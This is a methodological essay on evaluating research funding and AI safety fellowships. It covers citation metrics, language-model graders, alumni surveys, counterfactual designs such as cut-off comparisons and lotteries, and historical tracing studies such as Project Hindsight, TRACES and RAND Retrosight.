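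Totals can make ratings and citations seem to agree more closely than they do. In mathematics, the number of four-star papers at each institution correlated at 0.96 with the number of highly cited papers, because large departments have more of both, but the correlation between the shares was only 0.39. Traag and Waltman showed that two unrelated measures of quality can correlate at 0.7 to 0.8 once both are multiplied by an institution's size. A fellowship's total citations will probably also rise if it doubles its intake, so evaluators should compare results per fellow.

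A high correlation can also hide differences that matter to the people concerned. In physics, switching from expert ratings to citations would typically change an institution's number of four-star papers by 12%, up or down. Oxford would have 22% fewer, and Aberystwyth 255% more. Some of this difference comes from noise in the expert ratings. In Traag and Waltman's simulations, using different experts would change the numbers by 10% to 15% in many fields. But that range depends on their assumptions, because nobody had measured how often the panel members agreed with each other.

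The agreement may also be partly circular. Some panels had citation data, and other reviewers may have looked it up. More importantly for a funder, expert ratings and citation counts can agree on which research is academically impressive without showing whether it reduced a risk or saved a life. Traag and Waltman did not recommend replacing the panels. They noted that the Web of Science covers 90% to 95% of submitted work in the natural sciences but only about 10% to 30% in the arts and humanities. A field that publishes much of its work as forum posts and code has a similar problem.

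### What a paper count means in 2026

Papers have become much easier to produce. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). The previous doubling had taken eight years. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap, but submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

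Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools, but it is hard to say how much. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv and by 53% and 60% on two other servers after they began writing with language models. The researchers dated each author's first use of AI from the first paper that a detector flagged.

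*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) explains why this method is unreliable. If the detector has a 10% chance of flagging any paper, it will flag at least one in 34% of months when an author posts four papers, but in only 10% of months when the author posts one. Apparent adoption will therefore tend to coincide with a productive period. In simulations where AI had no effect, the method still found increases of a similar size. AI may well have raised output by this much or more, but this method can't establish whether it did.

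Papers don't necessarily get worse as their number grows. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and found that AI-assisted writing was not simply a sign of lower quality. An evaluator who threw out every paper flagged as AI-assisted would lose good research. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing no longer indicates quality in AI-assisted papers, so skimming the prose is a less useful check than it was. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on engagement. If that continues, a funder's paper count could rise while its portfolio becomes less varied.

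The growing number of papers also affects equal-age comparisons. A fellow who finished in 2026 has better writing and coding tools than one who finished in 2024, and twice as many new papers that might cite the result. Comparing each paper with others from the same field and year, as Traag and Waltman did, removes most of the inflation in citations, but it allows uncited papers to raise the percentile ranks of other papers. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, so the top 10% is the 100 most cited. If authors add another 1,000 papers that nobody cites, the top 10% becomes the 200 most cited, and 100 papers join it without gaining any citations.

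Changes in what a preprint server accepts can also distort the count. After arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) estimated that the rule could remove half the papers in Computers and Society, a category that includes technology policy. A governance fellowship's preprint count might then fall sharply for reasons unrelated to its fellows. The rule also misses most of the AI-generated papers it targets, since there were almost six times as many outside the review category as in it.

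### Language models as graders

If there are too many papers for experts to read, a funder could have a language model grade them. MATS does something similar with applicants. For its summer 2026 cohort, a language model scored about 2,200 applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the combined score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

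In MATS's analysis, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher combined score than an unranked applicant 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This overstates the model's accuracy, because mentors never got to rank most low-scoring applicants. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%, which probably understates how well the model judges applicants in general, since the weakest had already been screened out.

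The model did worse at predicting how fellows would perform. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, MATS ran a simple version of the model's sorting on two earlier cohorts. The sorting explained about 5% of the variation in mentor ratings (a correlation of 0.22), while the centralised review MATS used for cohort 9.0 explained about 17% (a correlation of 0.41). MATS considers the comparison unfair because the simple version left out most of the model's detailed scores. The samples were also small. With 60 fellows, three irrelevant variables would explain about 5% of the variation on average.

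A model has more to work from when it grades finished research than when it grades an application, but it is harder to know whether the grade is right. Suppose a funder compares the model's grades with those of one expert per paper, and experts agree with each other as weakly as they did on the Wellcome Trust papers, with a correlation of 0.36. Even a model that graded every paper's merit perfectly would correlate with the expert at only 0.6, the square root of 0.36. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be excellent if the model's grades reflected merit, but the model could also reach it by relying on the same cues that mislead experts, such as a famous journal or a confident abstract.

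Running the model many times and averaging its grades removes random variation between runs, but not any preference that all the runs share. Testing it on old papers is risky, because it may have learned from its training data which ones became famous. A funder could instead use papers too recent for the model to have seen, and record the grades before anyone knows how the work turned out. It could also have someone rewrite some of the papers in plainer or more impressive language, without changing the research, to check whether the writing affects the grades.

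## Career outcomes and what would have happened anyway

A research career can last decades, so if a fellowship of a few months brings someone into a field for good, most of what they contribute will come long after the fellowship's papers. Training programmes therefore count how many of their alumni go on to work in the field. Jobs are easy to check and far more common than major successes, so the figures stabilise sooner.

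These counts are incomplete because some alumni never tell the programme what they are doing now. The counts also include some people who would have ended up working in the field without the programme.

### Alumni who do not answer

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received responses from 72 alumni (46%), of whom 78% were doing alignment work.

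These percentages imply about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment work and 85 did not answer. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 56/157, or about 36%. If all of them did, it would be 141/157, or about 90%. In general, if a fraction *r* of alumni respond and a fraction *s* of respondents work in the field, the true share lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). This range is as wide as the non-response rate, here 54 percentage points.

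People who don't answer a survey are unlikely to have all done well or all done badly, but those who do badly may be less willing to respond. Generation, a job-training charity, reports in *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* that graduates without work are somewhat less likely to respond. Generation hears from more than 93% of its graduates in the first year, so the missing answers could change its placement rate by at most 7 points. After two to five years, it hears from only about 55%.

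MATS's survey gives a small hint of the same problem. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two more alumni who did so responded too late to be included. Adding them would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS says this would be misleading because several other alumni also responded late. Two people are weak evidence, but late responses are among the few clues to what the alumni who never responded are doing.

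A programme can also look up its alumni. The quantum science summer school described in *USEQIP* (2026) surveyed its 198 alumni, but only 36 replied, so the organisers also traced careers through public online profiles. In AI safety, Christopher Clay went through more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80% of alumni were still in the field. Clay calls the result directional because it rests on quick judgements without a formal definition of AI safety work. MATS also gave a figure of about 80% for its alumni when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. The true share in 2024 was therefore probably in the upper part of the range.

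The definition of alignment work affects the estimate as much as the missing answers do. The 78% in alignment work is made up of 49% who were working or interning and 29% who were researching independently. If the evaluator counts only the first group, the range for all alumni becomes 23% to 77%. Some independent researchers have a grant and a plan, while others are waiting for a job. Among the 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up to its 2024 extension phase, a third were doing independent research and 17% had not found employment. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded.

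Other programmes often publish less. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Kairos, which runs several talent programmes, identified around 80 participants who later took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. That is a useful minimum, but it can't be turned into a success rate without the total number of participants.

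MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its May 2026 analysis does little to update the employment figures. The table puts 94% of respondents from one extension cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI. Some people could belong in both categories, but probably not 94% of them. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

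The same analysis has a more useful table, on how alumni think MATS helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS's written summary ranks connections and résumés first and says alumni named skills less often, but the table contradicts this. The gap between 32 and 30 is too small to matter, but skills clearly mattered to alumni.

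### Two things that could have happened anyway

How much a fellowship changes what would have happened anyway depends partly on whether it improves fellows' skills or their résumés. Fellows who learn to run better experiments can do work they couldn't do before, while a better résumé may only help a fellow win a job that another good candidate would have got.

Thomas-Walters therefore argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows find jobs in AI safety, which the programme could truthfully advertise as an 80% placement rate, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. If employers would have found equally good people for 20 of the other 30 jobs, the programme has added 10 researchers to the field, or a few more if some of the displaced candidates found other jobs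 in it.

The usual evidence on the first condition is what alumni say. In the 2024 survey, 78% of MATS respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 75%, the programme was responsible for between 23% and 59% of the publications, depending on how many people gave each answer, which MATS did not report. Even careful respondents can only guess what would have happened without the programme.

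Another finding was that 30% of alumni would have come to MATS without any stipend (it paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023). Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that they were motivated enough to enter the field anyway. It may be, but they may also have expected to learn a great deal from the programme. Even determined people may not be able to find a mentor or a job in the field.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to speed up talented people's careers, and that getting people hired who otherwise wouldn't be is a secondary aim. Speeding up careers is a reasonable goal, but a placement rate doesn't measure it. If 100 fellows each start work six months earlier than they would have, the field gains 50 person-years of research, even if all of them would have been working in it three years later anyway. To measure this gain, an evaluator would have to compare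 the fellows' start dates with those of similar people who did not attend.

The second condition, about who else would have filled the job, requires evidence from employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of hiring, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the successful candidate. None of the 17 programmes had published anything like this. The answer may be changing quickly, because Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If the number of jobs doesn't keep up, more of those fellows will compete with each other.

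A programme can still help employers by finding and testing candidates for them, even if it doesn't increase the number of researchers. Some alumni also create jobs by founding organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. If he is right, this one result may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, but a placement rate counts it as a single placement.

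### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, one of the few attempts to estimate how many participants became researchers because of the camp.

Arb surveyed about 249 participants from every camp and received 24 responses. It also looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project and any follow-up to it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

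The cost per new researcher is the annual budget divided by the product of the number of participants and the conversion rate. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The table applies Arb's formula to each of its four possible conversion rates.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Rate | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone tracked who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900–$14,400 |
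| The same, without those who had research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600–$38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $3,600–$18,000 |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for no non-respondent | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,000–$187,000 |

Arb preferred the 7.9% figure and settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. That gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, Arb estimated that a one-year grant to learn the necessary skills cost about $53,000 and supporting a working AI safety researcher about $80,000 a year.

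Looking people up was a good decision because it removed most of the non-response problem. But excluding people with research experience doesn't show what would have happened without the camp. A beginner might have entered the field anyway, and an experienced machine learning researcher might have switched to safety because of the camp. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed it.

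The sample is also small. Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, eight conversions among 101 people are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The tracked camps may not represent later ones either, since the fourth camp had 32 participants and the ninth had 130. If the organisers had to accept less committed applicants to fill the extra places, the rate would fall.

According to the conflict-of-interest note, Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and Arb invited them and the organisers to comment before publication. Sam Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected to find that almost everyone was heading for AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their careers to the camp. Holton's surprise makes it less likely that the estimate was deliberately optimistic, but the estimate still depends on a judgement about each of the eight people.

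Arb did not try to measure the quality of the new researchers' work. Its formula gives someone who writes one minor paper the same weight as someone who leads an important project. A few people may do most of the good in this field, so the programme with the lowest cost per new researcher could easily have the highest cost per unit of useful research.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tries to account for these differences in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The work also has to take place now, because later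 research counts for less in the model.

The expected number of QARYs from one participant is

*Q* = *E* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *L*(*t*) *R*(*t*) *P*(*t*) *D*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

Here *E* is the value of an hour of the participant's work compared with a scientist's, including the chance that they become a researcher, and *A* is their ability. Inside the integral, *L* is the amount of research they do in year *t*, *R* is the relevance of the topic, *P* is their productivity compared with their peak, *D* is the discount for later work, and *S* is the chance that they are still in AI. The benefit of a programme is *Q* with the programme minus *Q* without it, summed over all participants.

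In the Center's example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do start research in two years and continue until year 60. They work on adversarial robustness, but would otherwise work on something irrelevant to safety. If every other factor equals 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

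This example does not discount later work. In its full model, the Center treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay. Adding only that discount to the example gives very different results.

| Fall in the value of research per year of delay | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 |
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 1.4 |

If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the programme looks 20 times less cost-effective than with no discount, for the same students. The Center for AI Safety chose 20% because a new research area often grows exponentially, so early work has more influence on it, and considers 30% plausible too. Others think that safety research will be more useful once researchers can study more advanced models. According to the Center, someone who believes that research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year would give up a year of research today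 for 0.23 years of research eight years from now. With the Center's own discount, they would need six years of research in return.

The relevance of the research can matter even more. The Center says the result could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of that relevance.

The full model covers four student programmes. Undergraduate research stipends produce 340 QARYs per million dollars, a university student group 140, an online-era summer course in machine learning safety 19, and the Atlas Fellowship for high school students 4.7.

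The Center ran the summer course itself and has since discontinued it. The rankings are more stable than the scores. Adding productivity, dropout and the discount for later work cut the stipends' score from 18,000 to 340, but it cut most of the other scores by similar factors. Only the student group's rank changes much when the discount changes, because some of its members are already PhD students and start doing research sooner.

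One estimate in the discussion of Arb's assessment put AI Safety Camp on the same scale. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars. With a 20% annual discount, those ten years count as about 4.5. If, in addition, only half of the new researchers become scientists and the rest count for nothing, the result falls to 75. A three-year delay before they start would roughly halve it again.

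The Center presents its model as a way to find out where people disagree, and it works well for that. It doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the chance that a student would have become a safety researcher anyway is one of its inputs. The Center took the inputs from practitioner surveys and its own staff's views, and says that most began as guesses after "a short moment of thought".

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

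To estimate what fellows would have done anyway, an evaluator needs to compare them with similar people who did not take part. Programmes already have a list of such people because they reject most of their applicants. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and admits everyone with at least 70 points. Someone with 71 points is probably not much better than someone with 69, so if the first group does much better afterwards, the fellowship is the likely reason. The evaluator fits the equation

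*Y* = *α* + *τA* + *β*(*X* − 70) + error

where *Y* is the outcome, such as working in the field after 18 months, *X* is the application score, and *A* is 1 for people who were admitted and 0 for the rest. The *β* term allows for stronger applicants doing better anyway, and *τ* is the jump at the cut-off, which estimates the effect of admission. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if the score really decides who gets in and nobody adjusts scores to push a favourite over the line.

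Economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), which examined applications to the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Attributing all of the winners' papers to the grants would therefore have greatly overstated the effect. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect was small because many researchers who were turned down found other funding.

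Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found a much larger effect among small companies that applied for US Department of Energy grants. An early-stage award of about $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for companies that had more trouble raising money. Together, the two studies suggest that support matters most for applicants with few alternatives, who may not be the ones with the best prospects.

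A fellowship may have a less clear cut-off than a grant agency. MATS's combined score for summer 2026 only decided which applicants reached the mentors, so no score separates the people who got in from those who did not. Among the applicants who reached them, mentors ranked about 13% of those in the bottom fifth by score and 37% of those in the top fifth, according to MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* The rate did not rise steadily with score, and fell from 30% in the third-lowest tenth to under 2% in the next.

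The only sharp cutoff in MATS's selection process is the score applicants needed to reach the mentors, and those who met it had only about a 13% chance of being ranked. If the fellowship raised a person's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, applicants just above the cutoff would be, on average, at most 2.6 points more likely to work in the field than those just below it. MATS could get a clearer result by using the mentors' ranked lists to compare the last people who received offers with the first people on the waiting list. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the waiting list.

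Thomas-Walters argues that scores close to a cut-off are nearly random, and cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Between the first assessment and a later one, the average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved up or down by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. This supports comparing people who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it, though the ratings are only one person's judgement.

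A more serious objection for a programme that depends on a few successes is that the comparison covers only borderline applicants. One organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said in the discussion that a typical course of 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth does not measure the course's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference for borderline applicants.

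Both could be right, because they concern different outcomes. The best applicants may be certain to enter the field even without the programme, but it may still change which problem they work on or whom they start an organisation with. A study that records only whether someone has a job in AI safety would miss these effects.

### Lotteries

A lottery removes the need to adjust for scores. If a programme has 200 suitable applicants for 100 places and draws names at random, the applicants who are drawn and those who are not should be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the offer. Because the lottery includes strong applicants as well as borderline ones, it measures the average effect across the whole group.

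Ryan Kidd gave several reasons why MATS doesn't want to do this. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the best applicants. Kidd also expects only a few years to remain before artificial general intelligence, so a weaker cohort could be harmful. He added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are good reasons not to randomise every place, but they are weaker for borderline applicants. A mentor who can't choose between two applicants loses little by tossing a coin. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the rest. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, as it does when comparing people just above and below a cut-off, but it would be more precise.

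The table shows what an evaluator could learn from each design with a fellowship of 100 people. It assumes that 40% of people would work in the field without the fellowship, that the evaluator can trace everyone, and that the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level.

| Design | Smallest effect it could reliably detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the alumni | None | Has no comparison group |
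| Compare 100 fellows with the 100 best rejected applicants | 20 points | Fellows may have been stronger from the start |
| Cut-off, with 100 people on each side | About 38 points | Applies only to borderline applicants |
| Lottery for all 100 places among 200 applicants | 20 points | Turns away some of the best applicants |
| Lottery for 50 places among 100 borderline applicants | About 28 points | Applies only to borderline applicants |

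The cut-off design is less precise than a lottery because admission depends on the score. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off, the score accounts for 75% of the variation in who gets in. Only the remaining quarter helps to separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of being a stronger applicant, so the design needs four times as many people to be as precise as a lottery. A study with 100 fellows that finds no clear effect may therefore have missed a large one.

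Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes for this reason. With ten fellowships of 100, a lottery could detect an effect of about 6 points, and a cut-off comparison could detect one of about 12. Hits are too rare for any of these designs to show whether a single fellowship produces more of them.

The cheapest option, comparing fellows with the best rejected applicants, is still worth doing. It needs no change to admissions, and if fellows were stronger to begin with, the gap will usually overstate the programme's effect. A small gap would then suggest that the programme had little effect. The evaluator should choose the outcome measure before looking at the data, and whoever classifies the careers should not know who was admitted. Past applicants may also need to give consent, because they submitted their details for a different purpose.

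### Rejected applicants who find another way in

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if rejected applicants join other programmes. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone who applied to every open fellowship and was rejected by several before MATS accepted them. A study of one of the fellowships that rejected this person would put them in the comparison group, and any later success would make that fellowship look less useful.

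Rejected applicants also come back. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked. Programmes may strengthen this effect by treating rejected applicants well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges programmes to send letters that direct people to other opportunities and help them improve. This helps the applicants but makes them a less clean comparison group.

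Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of working in the field from 40% to 60%, and 40% of the rejected applicants do another fellowship that works just as well. Then 48% of the rejected group will end up in the field, and the measured effect will be 12 points instead of 20. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 270 people in each group instead of about 97.

Leaving out the rejected applicants who found another programme would make the fellowship look better than it is, because they are probably the most able or determined people in the group. A safer method is to keep everyone and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share of people who did any fellowship. In the example, that is 12 points divided by 0.6, which gives the full 20. This calculation assumes that the fellowships are equally good, and it doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

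Which figure to use depends on what the funder is deciding. If it supports one fellowship among many, closing that fellowship would lose the 12 points, provided the others have room for the extra applicants. If it pays for most of the fellowships in the field and is considering cutting them all, the 20-point figure is the better guide.

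## Tracing back from breakthroughs and choosing the time window

Comparison groups can show what a programme does for a typical applicant, but major successes are too rare for them to detect. An evaluator can instead start with a known success and trace which earlier research it depended on and who paid for that research. She still has to choose which successes to start from, how far back to look and what to count as a contribution. In the 1960s, two US agencies made these choices differently and reached opposite conclusions about basic research.

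### Project Hindsight and TRACES

To find out whether its research spending was worthwhile, the US Defense Department had teams of scientists and engineers examine 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a howitzer (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project Hindsight*, 1969). The teams looked for science and technology that the previous generation of equipment had not used. They asked each system's engineers where each idea had come from, interviewed the people the engineers named, and continued until they reached whoever had the idea first.

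The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Most of the science was research on assigned problems. In 1967 Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, reported that only 0.3% of events, or about two, came from undirected science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than meet a particular need.

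The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds basic research, followed a year later with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them). About 70% of the events behind these innovations were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal.

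| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 military systems | Five innovations, none of them weapons |
| How far back | Mostly to 1945, and to 1935 for science | As far as the 1850s |
| Unit of counting | A new idea and the work that tested it | A key event in research or development |
| Share credited to basic research | 9% science, including 0.3% undirected | About 70% non-mission |

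Much of the disagreement comes from the time window. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, about as far back as Hindsight looked. Suppose an innovation depended on 70 basic and 30 applied research events, and 10 of the basic and 25 of the applied events happened in the last 20 years. An evaluator who looks back 20 years will credit basic research with 10 of 35 events, or 29%, while one who looks back a century will credit it with 70%.

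The choice of starting point also affected the results. A missile and its replacement both depend on Newton's laws, so comparing the two leaves out Newton's contribution. Fewer than 16% of Hindsight's technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. TRACES had the opposite bias, because it stopped at the point of innovation and left out the engineering that improves a product afterwards. In Hindsight, 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile happened after its development had begun.

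Both studies also relied on counting events, which hides differences in their importance. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended weighting all events equally by pointing out that a transistor would be useless in a missile's guidance computer without good capacitors and power supplies. The missile did need all of these parts, but they may not have been equally hard to replace. If engineers could have found another capacitor within a year, losing the original one would have mattered much less than losing the transistor. The office also singled out transistor technology as one of four groups of scientific advances on which many systems relied.

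The office nevertheless used the number of events and their typical cost to suggest that a science budget might reasonably be about a tenth the size of a weapons technology budget. If a few events carry most of the value, this kind of calculation could give a figure that is far too high or far too low.

Two teams separately traced the origins of the same torpedo and got nearly the same breakdown by funder, type of organisation and cost, although one examined almost 40% more events. Careless fieldwork therefore doesn't explain the low figure for science. But repeating a method can't reveal a bias that comes from the method. Each agency's choices happened to favour the kind of research it had most reason to defend, so an evaluator should settle the time window and the unit of counting before seeing the results.

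### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection process while ignoring the ones that didn't. Any study that begins with successes is vulnerable to it.

The Hindsight teams found at least four cases in which a researcher's peers doubted an approach, and the researcher moved away, found new funding and produced what became the dominant technology. The office concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. That may be good advice, but the teams started from equipment that worked, so they could not have found researchers who moved away and failed, and if there were 400 of those, the doubtful peers were nearly always right.

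Tracing back shows what share of hits came from a certain type of project. A funder needs to know what share of that type became hits. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(hit | type) = P(type | hit) × P(hit) / P(type)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects were cautious and 100 were bold, and that nine cautious projects and three bold ones became hits. The hit rate was 1% for cautious projects and 3% for bold ones, but an evaluator who looked only at the 12 hits might conclude that caution was the better strategy. To compare the hit rates, the evaluator also needs P(type), the share of all projects that were of each type, which requires a list of all the projects.

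Even a comparison with total spending can mislead if the definition of success is too narrow. From 1945 to 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. So the office expected about 40% of the knowledge used in the department's weapons to come from research that others had paid for, but only about 5% did. It took this as evidence that the department couldn't rely on others for what it needed. That is a fair conclusion about weapons, but it doesn't mean the other research was less productive, because a project that led to a vaccine would not have counted as a success.

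The office did not study failures, partly because they are hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but supplied a lot of technology to other systems. I think this is a better argument for including failures than for leaving them out, because an evaluator who looked only at whether Navaho entered service would have missed most of its value.

### Following grants forward

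The remedy for survivorship bias is to start with a complete list of grants, successful or not, and follow them forward. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, has done this for arthritis, cardiovascular and mental health research. Its Retrosight method typically takes research that is 10 to 25 years old and traces its effects up to the present, according to RAND's *Lessons from Three Retrosight Studies Suggest Taking a 'DECISIVE' Approach to Research*.

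*Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) describes the cardiovascular study. The team began with 1,347 grants that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993, so at least 14 years had passed since each project started. They surveyed the lead researchers to roughly gauge each project's impact, then sorted the projects by country, size, type of research and apparent impact, and picked projects at random from each group.

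For each of the 29 selected projects, the team interviewed researchers and users, read the documents and analysed citations. They organised the results with the Payback Framework, which has five categories of benefit.

| Category | Projects with some impact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 29 of 29 | 16 articles on blood vessel growth, with 849 citations |
| Training and future research | 29 of 29 | A stroke project that supported two PhDs and helped its leader set up a research group |
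| Policy and product development | 23 of 29 | National guidelines on language disorders after a stroke |
| Health | 19 of 29 | Better survival after cardiac arrest, from a study of defibrillators in Scottish ambulances |
| Wider economy | 10 of 29 | An Australian business supplying genetically modified animals, which exports 80% of its services |

A panel of nine then scored every project from 0 to 9 in each category, with 9 for the greatest impact in the set. After meeting for two days to discuss its largest disagreements, the panel scored the projects again, and the researchers used the median scores.

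Projects that produced more knowledge did not have more impact outside academia, so a funder that judged them by their papers would have learned little about the projects' effect on patients. Clinical research did more for policy and health than basic research, which had more academic impact. As with Hindsight, the advantage of clinical research may depend on the time window. RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011) limits the finding to a period of 15 to 20 years.

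RAND also found that a minority of projects produced most of the economic impact. The panel's scores have an upper limit, so they can't show how uneven the results were. About half the sample came from projects that already looked successful, so the numbers in the table aren't estimates for all 1,347 grants. If such projects made up only a fifth of all grants, and included eight of the ten sampled projects with economic benefits, the share of all grants with economic benefits would be 0.2 × 8/15 + 0.8 × 2/14, or about 22%, rather than the 34% in the sample.

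Sampling more of the promising projects was still a good way to find hits. A random sample of 29 has only a 25% chance of including any of the best 1% of grants. If all of that 1% were among the fifth that looked successful, drawing 15 from that fifth raises the chance to 54%.

Some survivorship bias probably remained. The team could only choose researchers who had answered its survey, and of the first 28 it picked, six declined and three case studies were never finished. The team found replacements, but people whose projects went badly may have been harder to find or less willing to talk. The case studies show that a grant contributed to a treatment or guideline, but they have no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

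### Small exploratory grants at the NSF

Between 1990 and 2006, NSF programme directors could give small grants to untested ideas without consulting outside reviewers. They made 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million. Wagner and Alexander's team at the research company SRI International evaluated the grants for the NSF. Their paper, *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), concludes that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results.

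Most of the people who contributed to that judgement had some stake in it. The evaluators surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, of whom 80% responded, and asked programme directors which projects had been transformative. SRI's analysts chose examples from these nominations, preferring grants from before 2002, and checked them against citations and other documents. The checks make the individual cases more credible, but Wagner and Alexander give no count or scoring rule to support the 10% figure. They describe these successes as creating new fields of inquiry, which would mean about 500 new fields from one small programme. The category must be much broader than that description, as with the European Research Council's breakthroughs.

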